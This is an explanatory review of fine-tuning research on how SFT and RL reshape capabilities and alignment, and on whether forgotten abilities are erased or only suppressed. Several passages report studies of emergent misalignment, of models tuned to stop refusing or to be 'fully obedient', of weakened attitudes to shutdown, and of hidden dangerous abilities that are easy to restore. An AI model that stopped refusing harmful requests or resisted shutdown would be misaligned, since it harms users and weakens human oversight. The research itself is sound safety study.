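Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, admit ignorance and resist flattery. Later tuning can change these behaviors even when the new data is unrelated to them. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tuned four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on code. They measured 15 behaviors, including refusals, truthfulness, agreement with a user's mistaken opinions, social bias and stated willingness to accept shutdown.

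They averaged the results for mathematics and code, which gave 60 measurements for each training method. A measurement counted as equivalent to the parent's only if the statistics ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in either direction:

| | SFT | RL with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the parent | 32 | 47 |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Too uncertain to classify | 10 | 10 |
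| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |

SFT changed some kinds of behavior a great deal, with shifts from −26.0 to +18.4 points, where positive numbers are improvements. The largest effects were on safety and on attitudes to human control. Of the 60 measurements, 30 got worse, 28 got better and two stayed the same. Of the two mathematics-tuned copies tested on HarmBench, one improved and the other got worse.

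All three shifts under RL occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It became better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up more facts. Results labeled "equivalent" can still include small changes, so they do not show that RL left behavior unchanged.

The tests of attitudes to human control are weaker evidence than the tests of refusals. They compare the probabilities a model assigns to two written answers to a question about, for example, being shut down. The more probable answer may differ from what the model would do as an agent with access to real systems.

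The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because Elcock and colleagues used learning rates two to four times higher for SFT than for RL and trained each combination of model, method and data only once. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 models trained with RL, whose average IFEval score fell only from 42.8 to 42.6. The parents of these models were reasoning models that already followed instructions rather poorly, so their scores had less room to fall than those of the parents in the SFT comparison.

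Stopping SFT early would probably not have prevented the changes. One model tuned on mathematics had already dropped 7.4 points on IFEval at the first checkpoint, and was down 11.8 points by the end. Some other behaviors, such as agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, got worse early and then partly recovered.

A penalty for moving away from the parent helped more. Elcock and colleagues added β times the KL divergence from the parent to the SFT loss and repeated the training on two of the models. With β at 0.05, 33 of 112 measurements shifted, compared with 32 without the penalty. With β at 0.5, only 13 shifted, and the average change fell from 4.68 points to 2.29. Because the penalty discourages any movement, it also reduced some of the improvements.

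*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, called emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o was tuned to write insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026).

Having the parent revise the tuned model's answers does not reliably restore refusals. Tang and colleagues tested this with seven models that other developers had edited to stop them refusing. The parents gave harmful answers to 17.4% of HarmBench's requests, and the edited models to 71.1%. When the parents revised the edited models' answers, the rate was still 62.3%, which reversed only 16% of the increase. They suggest that the parents checked whether each answer met the request without first considering whether the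 request was safe to fulfil.

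## Why some tuning causes larger losses than other tuning

Two models tuned on the same subject can lose very different amounts of general ability. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Narrow data may cause the loss because it doesn't train the model's other abilities. Large updates may cause it because each training step then changes more of the network than the new task requires. Training on answers the model would rarely produce on its own may also cause it, because tuning then has to change how the model usually responds as well as teach it the task.

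Each explanation suggests a different remedy for the law firm's extraction model. If narrow data is the problem, the firm should mix general examples with its contracts. If large updates are the problem, it should lower the learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. If unfamiliar answers are the problem, it should use RL, which trains on the model's own answers, or rewrite its reference lists in the style the model already uses.

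### Three ways of tuning on the same mathematics

Tuning models on the same questions with different methods can show whether narrow data alone explains the losses. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compares three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, tuned on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies had SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and filtered for correct final answers. One learned from solutions with long reasoning, and the other from solutions written with that model's reasoning mode off. The third had RL with a reward for correct final answers and no penalty for moving away from the base model.

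| Test | Parent | SFT with reasoning | SFT without reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
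| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The first four tests cover mathematics, and the last four need little reasoning. Both SFT copies lost about 27 points on IFEval, while the RL copy lost nothing and also learned the most mathematics. So tuning on narrow questions doesn't always cause a loss. It may still make one more likely, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no copy tuned on varied questions.

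The RL copy also stayed closer to its parent. On IFEval's prompts, its KL divergence from the parent was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the copy tuned on solutions without reasoning. When one prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angular brackets, the parent would have ranked 14 tokens differently in the RL copy's answer and 158 in an SFT copy's. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Maybe", which suit long mathematical reasoning but are of little use in an email.

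But the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL. The same rate can change a model's weights by different amounts under the two methods, but with a fifty-fold difference, update size could explain much of the result.

Huan and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal activity had shifted, and took the results as further evidence that RL preserves a model better. The figures for the four general tests support this less clearly. The shift was 36.9 for the RL copy, 38.2 for the copy tuned on reasoning and 113.7 for the copy tuned without it. The copy tuned on reasoning had the largest losses of the three, although its activity had shifted barely more than the RL copy's.

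### The Transferability Index

To compare models that learned different amounts of mathematics, Huan and colleagues divide the change on other tests by the gain in mathematics. For a group of tests g, let ΔR_g be the average relative change from the parent's scores. The Transferability Index is then

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

A positive index means that the other tests improved along with mathematics, and a negative one means that they got worse. These are the values for the four general tests, calculated from the individual scores:

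| Tuning | Mathematics (ΔR_math) | General tests (ΔR_g) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with reasoning | +157.0% | −64.8% | −41 |
| SFT without reasoning | +18.0% | −45.1% | −250 |
| RL | +175.9% | +51.6% | +29 |

The index measures how much general ability a model lost for each unit of mathematics it gained. The copy tuned on reasoning lost more general ability than the copy tuned without it, but its index looks six times better because its gain in mathematics, the denominator, was almost nine times as large. The index could help a developer choose between training methods, but it does not measure how much a model forgot overall. A model that learned almost no mathematics would have a very large positive or negative index.

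Low starting scores distort the index further. Most of the RL copy's 51.6% gain comes from CoQA, where its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, an increase of 182%. Without CoQA, the average gain is about 8%. The copy tuned without reasoning has an index of +742 on four other reasoning tests, although it did worse than its parent on two of them. Nearly all of that figure comes from a planning test on which the parent scored only 10.7.

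Some of the paper's summary figures also don't match its individual scores. It lists an average of 60.0 for the RL copy on the other reasoning tests, but the four scores average 51.0. Recalculating the index for these tests gives +86 for SFT with reasoning and +84 for RL, instead of the paper's +69 and +80, so RL has no advantage on these tests by this measure.

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for other models. On the general tests, it was negative for all nine models tuned with SFT and positive for five of the six tuned with RL. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned parents, which had more instruction-following ability to lose, whereas all six RL models started from pretrained ones. The best evidence among these models comes from a pair tuned from the same parent on a broader set of 232,000 problems. The index was −57 for the SFT model and +39 for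 the RL model.

### Smaller steps

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that the severe forgetting reported after tuning is largely due to high learning rates. They tuned models on two tasks that open models do badly. In MedCalc, a model reads a patient note and works out a clinical value, such as a stroke-risk score. In ESCI, it labels a product as an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant.

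The table gives their MedCalc results, averaged over three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The general score is an average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, without HumanEval for the Gemma model. The rows below standard SFT show methods meant to reduce forgetting.

| Method | Medical, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
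| Penalty on changes to the weights | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Reweighting whole examples (FLOW) | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Reweighting tokens (TALR) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Averaging weights with the parent | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

With standard SFT, increasing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised the medical calculation score by 2.4 points but lowered general performance by 31 points. Lin and colleagues show the untuned models' scores only in a plot, but the weight-averaged models had barely learned the task, so their general performance score of 72.7 is a rough estimate of the starting level. Standard SFT at the lower rate therefore probably lowered general performance by only a few points.

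The low learning rate requires many updates. The Gemma model reached its best medical score after about 12 passes through the data, or roughly 7,600 updates, while Huan's SFT copies had about 140 updates. A rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues tuned a coding model on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best and 5 × 10⁻⁷ hindered learning.

The choice of general tests affects how serious the damage looks. The higher rate did less harm on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag than on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because picking a short answer is easier than writing a long solution.

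### What the bound implies

Lin and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate with an upper bound on the general loss:

ΔL(P₁) ≤ k₁Δ* + k₂Δ*²λ.

Here P₁ is general text that the model already predicts well, and ΔL(P₁) is the rise in the model's average prediction error on that text. Δ* is the improvement the developer wants on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate makes λ smaller.

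There are two terms because each step can do two kinds of damage, one proportional to the step's size and the other to its square. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps training needs to reach the same improvement, so the total proportional damage stays the same. The squared damage is a quarter as large per step, so its total is halved.

If k₁ is 0.1, k₂ is 0.5 and Δ* is 2 (invented values), the bound is 0.2 + 2λ. Reducing the step size λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound from 0.4 to 0.22, but no step size can bring it below 0.2, the part that comes from learning the task at all.

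This is only an upper bound on the loss, and proving that small steps do less harm would require a lower bound. It also approximates training as a gradual blending of the model's probabilities with those of the new data. Still, it fits the experiments, in which a lower learning rate reduced the loss but did not always eliminate it.

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend mainly on "hard" tokens, which are tokens in the training answers to which the model assigns a low probability, so update size is connected with unfamiliar answers. A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard tokens per example. If a worked answer has 16 hard tokens and a bare label has one, the largest safe step is four times as large for labels. Consistent with this, models trained on ESCI labels alone tolerated a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ about as well as 10⁻⁶.

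### Giving hard tokens less weight

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, reduces the influence of hard tokens. It multiplies the loss on each token by

w = p^(1/τ),

where p is the probability the model currently gives to that token and τ controls how sharply the weight falls. In one MedCalc example, the model gives a low probability to the number 3 in a conversion factor, probably because it had rarely met that factor in pretraining. Suppose the 3 has a probability of 0.05 and an ordinary word nearby has 0.9. In standard SFT, the number contributes 28 times as much loss as the word. With τ at 1, it contributes only 1.6 times as much.

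Giving hard tokens less weight can be a problem because they may be exactly what the model needs to learn. With τ fixed at 1, a Qwen model never got more than 21.7% of the medical calculations right, compared with 58.3% when τ varied. Lin and colleagues therefore recalculate τ from each batch's typical loss, so that hard tokens keep more weight when the whole batch is difficult. They also set a minimum weight of 0.01. As the model learns, tokens that were hard become easier and gain weight.

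At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the medical calculation score by 1.6 points, the best result at that rate among the methods that learned the task well. But standard SFT at the lower rate did almost as well on the medical task and scored 69.2 on the general tests, 19 points more than TALR at the higher rate. Lowering the learning rate, the simpler change, was therefore much more effective here. At the lower rate, TALR raised general performance by 2.5 points but lowered medical performance by 3.3 points.

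### Whether LoRA had a fair test

LoRA's poor results here are weak evidence against the method, because it had hardly learned the task. Its medical score rose from 18.1 at the lower learning rate to 26.6 at the higher one, still far below the 53.4 of standard SFT. There is no reason to expect LoRA to need the same learning rate as full tuning, so a fair test would raise LoRA's rate until it matched standard SFT on medical calculation, then compare the general scores.

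LoRA's general average is also misleading. Gemma's general score was exactly 12.41 at both learning rates, although its medical scores differed by 16 points. This suggests a fault in the output format or the scoring. Without Gemma, LoRA's general average at the higher rate is 66.2, compared with 43.8 for standard SFT. So the experiment doesn't show that LoRA protects general ability poorly, or that it could protect it well while learning the task. In CapTrack's tests, changing LoRA's learning rate did not remove the trade-off.

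Lin and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT with a coefficient of 0.001 and found almost no benefit, probably because the penalty was too weak. Elcock and colleagues saw no benefit at 0.05 either, but a clear one at 0.5, though the two teams may have calculated the penalty differently.

### RL's Razor

The bound suggests that unfamiliar answers matter as well as step size. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make this the centre of their account. They propose that forgetting depends on how far tuning moves a model's answers on the new task, measured by

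KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) log( p₀(y) / p(y) ),

where p₀ is the parent, p is the tuned model and the sum runs over possible answers y. They average this over prompts from the new task. A developer can therefore calculate it during training without testing any of the model's older abilities.

Suppose a contract sets delivery for 1 June 2025 and the law firm accepts the date in either of two styles. The parent gives the right date 60% of the time, usually in words. The table compares three invented ways of raising that to 96%:

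| Reply | Parent | After RL | After SFT on "2025-06-01" | After SFT on "1 June 2025" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2025 (right) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 2025-06-01 (right) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 1 July 2025 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence from the parent | – | 0.64 | 1.96 | 0.71 |

RL rewards both right answers equally, so it takes probability from the wrong answer and keeps the right ones in their original ratio of five to one. For RL, the sum is 0.5 log(0.50/0.80) + 0.1 log(0.10/0.16) + 0.4 log(0.40/0.04), or 0.64. SFT on the numerical style gives equally accurate answers but moves the model three times as far, because it also reverses the model's preference between the two styles, which has no effect on accuracy. SFT on the model's usual style moves it only slightly further than RL does. On this account, SFT does harm when its reference answers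 differ from the model's own in ways that the task doesn't require.

The paper is named after this preference for the nearest solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions that neural networks don't strictly meet, RL with a right-or-wrong reward settles on the fully correct behaviour closest to the parent's. Their proof also measures distance in the other direction, averaging over the new model's answers instead of the parent's.

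### Evidence for the KL account

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues used RL or SFT to tune dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, varying the settings. They compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six general tests. General scores stayed nearly unchanged as the model learned the task with RL, but fell with SFT, most sharply when the task was mathematics.

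The learning rates in this comparison ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL, which removes most of the difference in rates that weakens Huan's comparison. It doesn't address Lin's argument, because it didn't include SFT on a language model at 10⁻⁶. A smaller experiment used both methods to train a robot-control model to pick up a can, at rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. RL again did less damage to the model's earlier skill at opening and closing drawers.

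To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train thousands of times. It had learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, with any even digit accepted as a label for an image of an even digit. They then tuned it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever tuning method they used. The size of the change in the weights accounted for between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure.

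The small network also let Shenfeld and colleagues test the cause directly. They calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing answers and used it for SFT. With these labels, the network forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. These results are the best evidence that the training answers matter more than the algorithm.

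Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and penalises wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers tuned models on the chemistry questions with four methods. RL using only the model's correct answers preserved general ability about as well as ordinary RL. SimPO, a preference method that penalises wrong answers but uses answers from other models, reduced it about as much as SFT. The protection therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

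The evidence is weaker for language models, where KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates. They cannot explain why a large change on the new task would damage unrelated abilities.

Earlier results show that the choice between SFT and RL does not by itself determine how much ability a model loses. InstructGPT lost far more reading ability in RL than in SFT. Its reward came from a model of human preferences, which could keep favouring changes in style after the answers were already correct, whereas a right-or-wrong reward scores all correct answers the same. CapTrack found much smaller losses with DPO than with SFT, although DPO, like SimPO, usually trains on answers collected in advance. A likely reason is that DPO's loss function, unlike SimPO's, compares the probability the model gives each answer with the probability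 its parent gives it.

### Losses that longer training reversed

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, question whether SFT on reasoning causes a lasting loss at all. They tuned Huan's parent model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. The learning rate was the same 5 × 10⁻⁵, but they went through the data eight times. These are averages over three training runs:

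| Updates | IFEval | Average length of IFEval responses (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 61.7 | 6,900 |
| 320 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 68.4 | 3,800 |

Instruction following fell sharply and then recovered to slightly above the parent model's level, although the training data contained only mathematics. Early in training, responses were close to the 32,768-token limit. The model had apparently learned to reason at length before it learned to reach an answer, so a test at that point would have scored rambling responses.

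Short training can't fully explain Huan's result, however. Huan's SFT copies had about 140 updates, each using twice as many examples as Ren's, and scored about 42 on IFEval. Ren's model scored 58.2 after 80 updates and 61.7 after 160. Scoring may account for part of the difference. Ren and colleagues graded only the text after the reasoning, and Huan and colleagues don't mention doing this when they describe their scoring. If the reasoning counted, a model could fail an instruction such as "use no commas" before it began its answer. But Huan's copy tuned without reasoning did just as badly, so something else must also differ.

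Recovery also depended on the model. Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2 to 26.5 on IFEval and recovered only to 42.3 by the end. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little or got worse on every test. Very aggressive training also did harm. The 14-billion-parameter model declined on most tests, including mathematics, when it was trained for 16 passes at twice the learning rate without lowering the rate over time.

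One of Ren's results seems to contradict Lin's advice to use a low learning rate. After one pass through the data, the IFEval score was 54.3 at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ but only 40.5 at 10⁻⁵, and a second pass at the lower rate raised it only to 41.6. The model trained at the lower rate was probably still in the early dip, whereas Lin's models were trained for thousands of updates on much shorter explanations. Training briefly on long reasoning at a low rate may leave a model at its worst point, so a developer who lowers the rate should also train for longer.

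### Answers matter more than the subject

Ren and colleagues also kept the mathematics questions the same and changed the answers, which tests narrow data against unfamiliar answers more directly. For a further comparison, they used solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. These are the final scores of Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training answers | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
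|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning by Qwen3-32B | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Solutions written by people, of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 91.5 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Narrowness was a poor predictor of loss in these experiments. Training on the human-written solutions lowered all three scores, while training on the machine-written solutions to the same questions raised them. Countdown is much narrower than mathematics, yet training on it improved coding and lowered the IFEval score by only about three points.

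The result is consistent with the KL account, since answers by a larger model of the same family are probably closer than terse human solutions to what the tuned model would write. But many of the human solutions skipped steps, so their low quality may have caused the loss. Tuning on correct and complete human solutions would separate the two explanations.

The dip and recovery in IFEval scores are harder to explain by KL divergence. If SFT moves a model steadily further from its parent, forgetting should grow throughout training. But the KL divergence may have peaked early, since response lengths on mathematics also rose steeply and then fell. Ren and colleagues saved their intermediate models, so measuring each one's KL divergence on mathematics problems would show whether it did. If it kept rising while IFEval scores recovered, KL divergence would not predict forgetting in general. Shenfeld's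 SFT models went through their data only once or twice, so they may have stopped training before the point where recovery begins.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same questions, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. This shows that RL's advantage in Huan's experiment depends on how long and on what data the SFT model trains. It doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because Ren and colleagues did not match total compute and RL is sensitive to the design of its reward.

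Refusals did not recover along with the general scores. After training on long reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests much more often. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning caused a far smaller increase. By a rule-based count, the 14-billion-parameter model justified complying with the request, for example by calling it educational, in 67.3% of its responses after training with the reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before any tuning.

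## Whether lost abilities are erased or only unused

Ren's Qwen model trained on mathematics problems, which are unlikely to have taught it to follow instructions again from scratch, so much of that skill probably survived the dip. Forgetting is behavioural when a model stops doing something it used to do, and representational when the information behind that behaviour disappears from the model's internal activity. A developer may be able to repair purely behavioural forgetting with little training, but a dangerous ability that tuning has only hidden may be just as easy to restore.

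### Prompts, probes and retraining

As with a capability gap, the simplest test is to change the prompt. If the law firm's extraction model answers "Summarise this lease" with a list of dates, but writes a good summary when asked for a letter to the tenant, it can still summarise.

A probe instead examines the model's internal activity. It is usually a simple classifier that predicts something from that activity, such as whether a lease is for a home or a shop. If its predictions are correct on new examples, the information is present, though the model may not use it.

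Brief retraining is the most practical test and the hardest to interpret, because it can revive an old ability or, as with the protein models, teach a missing one. The best control is to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the ability. If the tuned model improves much faster than the control, some of the ability had survived, but if both improve equally fast, the retraining taught it to them.

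Tests of whether an ability is erased or only unused can disagree. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a reasoning model that was drilled on repeated solutions and lost more under further tuning than a comparison model trained only once. Forcing the drilled model to finish its reasoning before ending its reply recovered 43% of the loss after one kind of further tuning and none after another. These results met the criterion the researchers had set in advance for lost ability. But they dropped that claim after five training updates closed 98% of the gap in the first case and about as much in the second. The same updates barely changed the comparison model, which suggests that they restored an old skill, although the comparison model had also lost less and so had less to regain.

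### Forgetting as a mistake about the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, explain forgetting as a mistaken inference about which task a prompt is asking for. In the summary that Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) give in *CPR for LLMs*, tuning skews this inference towards the tuning data and so suppresses abilities the model already had. One way to write the idea is

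p(answer | prompt) = Σₖ p(task k | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, task k).

Suppose that before tuning on contracts, the lawyer's model responds to a request about a French lease with a summary 95% of the time. After tuning, it writes a summary 10% of the time and a list of dates 90% of the time. The model may still summarise as well as before when it attempts a summary.

If this is right, tuning should harm performance most on prompts that resemble the tuning data, and making a prompt less like that data should restore some of the lost performance. Kotha's team tested such prompts, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different prompt restored lost abilities. Hewitt's mathematics-tuned model also fits this account, since it used the layout of its training solutions mainly for questions that looked like school problems.

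In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning or by adding a meaningless suffix to the instruction. The suffix is better evidence that the abilities were not erased, because it doesn't give the model any of the solution.

Prompting does not always help, even when the knowledge seems intact. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) reports that models tuned on TRACE's sequence of tasks became less accurate when the prompt contained an instruction, but gained 1.93 points on average on knowledge tests without one. The models scored 14.67 points lower with solved examples in the prompt than with none. Harmon's code models, by contrast, did much better with examples.

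### Facts that survive a collapse

Invented facts make it easier to rule out reteaching, because researchers know exactly what a model was trained on. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on statements about 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays and employers. They tuned it to answer questions about those people, then tuned it on questions about 20,000 new ones.

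Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of the last training stage, which ran for tens of thousands of steps. To test whether the facts were lost, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half, whose facts were not in the retraining data. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%. The retraining could have retaught the model how to answer, but it could not have taught the facts being tested, such as when a particular invented person was born. The recovery test was also stricter than the original, because it required the whole answer to be right, while the original checked only the first token.

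Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model kept its knowledge and lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question-answering stage had, which suggests that they were undoing it. Later steps moved in different directions, especially in the bottom layers, the ones nearest the input. The remedy they propose is to freeze those layers during further tuning:

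| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Best of four existing methods that store no old data | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| 20% of the old data mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% of the old data mixed in | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing layers helped a good deal, but the model still couldn't answer most of the old questions, even though retraining showed that it had kept nearly all the facts. Freezing can also prevent learning. When the team edited facts in a Llama model over ten rounds, freezing one layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51.5%.

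Their safety experiment is less conclusive. Tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and tuning on ten refusals restored it to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to teach safe behaviour from scratch, but the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have scored just as well. Giving the same ten refusals to a model without safety training would have been a useful control.

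*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes the same early collapse, within about a hundred steps, when researchers tuned a model on facts about new people. Tuning on people the model had already learned about did not cause the collapse.

Palit and colleagues recovered old facts without any retraining. They pretrained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people. Each group had its own half of the possible answers to each question, so the groups never shared an employer or a home town. Then they tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly returned as the model learned about the new people, even though the first group never appeared in the new data. After that, it slowly declined.

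To explain this, they split the change in the scores that the model gives to possible answers:

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t).

Here z(t) is the set of scores for one old fact at step t, c is the average change over all the old facts of that type, and v is the change specific to that fact. Early tuning pushes every answer towards the half of the possible answers that contains the new facts' answers, so the model places a person from Boston in some city in the other half. Later the push makes it harder to tell the new people apart, and training reduces it. Subtracting c, which involves no training and so cannot have taught the model anything, removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

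A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a real language model, tested on 422 facts it already knew. When the model was trained on new facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered, perhaps because the type of product hints at the manufacturer and so the shared push stays useful. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. This evidence is less clean, because the edit also moves the weights slightly back toward the parent model and lowers recall of the new facts. But the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit did more than undo some of the training.

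### A grammar with deleted rules

Knowledge of facts still eroded slowly in Palit's experiments. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both fast and slow forgetting in a setting where they knew every rule the model had learned.

Their text comes from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, and further rules replace each of those with another pair. After four rounds there are 16 tokens, and the model receives only these. In the main experiment, each symbol has six possible pairs at every level, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so the tokens determine every symbol they came from. The grammar can produce about 11 trillion sequences, far too many to memorise.

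The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this text for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on text made with the remaining pairs. The new text omits the deleted rules, as an alignment dataset may omit a task, but doesn't contradict them.

They measured behaviour by the share of deleted rules in the text that the model generated. This share was about 50% at first and quickly fell to nearly zero. Low-level rules, which govern neighbouring tokens, disappeared first. The time for level ℓ was roughly proportional to

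k^(ℓ/2),

where k is the number of pairs kept. With k = 3, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher rules affect the next token less, so training pushes against them more weakly. Their derivation strictly covers only the bottom level, and they leave open why the formula also fits the others.

For the internal representation, they took a sequence x and made a copy, Rx, in which a deleted synonym replaced one kept pair. The two versions mean the same for what comes next. The measure is

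q = (1/d) · average of h(x) · h(Rx),

where h is the model's internal activity, standardised and written as d numbers. A value near 1 means that the model treats the synonyms alike. It stayed there long after the deleted rules had vanished from the model's own text, and began to fall only after training had run orders of magnitude longer.

The model could also still use what it represented. When the context contained deleted rules but the next token followed a kept one, its predictions stayed close to the best possible until q began to fall, and then got worse.

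### Why the representation fades

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random drift. Their training method, Adam, makes steps of roughly the same size, set by the learning rate η. After t steps in the same direction, the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so the distance is proportional to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

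Experiments at three learning rates matched this. Tripling the rate made the behaviour disappear about three times sooner and the representation about nine times sooner. If language models behave the same way, this is another reason to use the low learning rates that Lin and colleagues recommend, because a lower rate delays the loss of the representation more than it delays learning.

Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the researchers changed the loss so that training stopped pushing against tokens that were already very improbable, and the representation faded on the same schedule. In the second, they added a pull towards the pretrained weights. When it was strong enough, the representation lasted for the whole run, but the model still stopped producing the deleted rules.

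### Relearning the deleted rules

The team then trained the tuned models on the full grammar again and compared them with a new, randomly initialised model. When this retraining began after the fast loss but before the slow one, the tuned models relearned the upper three levels much faster than the new model learned them, so they had kept something useful. When it began after the slow loss, they relearned only the top level faster, and took longer than the new model on the other three.

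Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of how much of a lost ability survives. The bottom level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while its representation was intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed before the representation began to fade. The comparison used only one training run.

Prompting did not get tuned models to use the deleted rules again. When the team gave a tuned model half a sequence containing deleted rules, the model usually interpreted it correctly but continued with kept rules. A tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the model had lost rules it could still interpret.

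### From the grammar to language models

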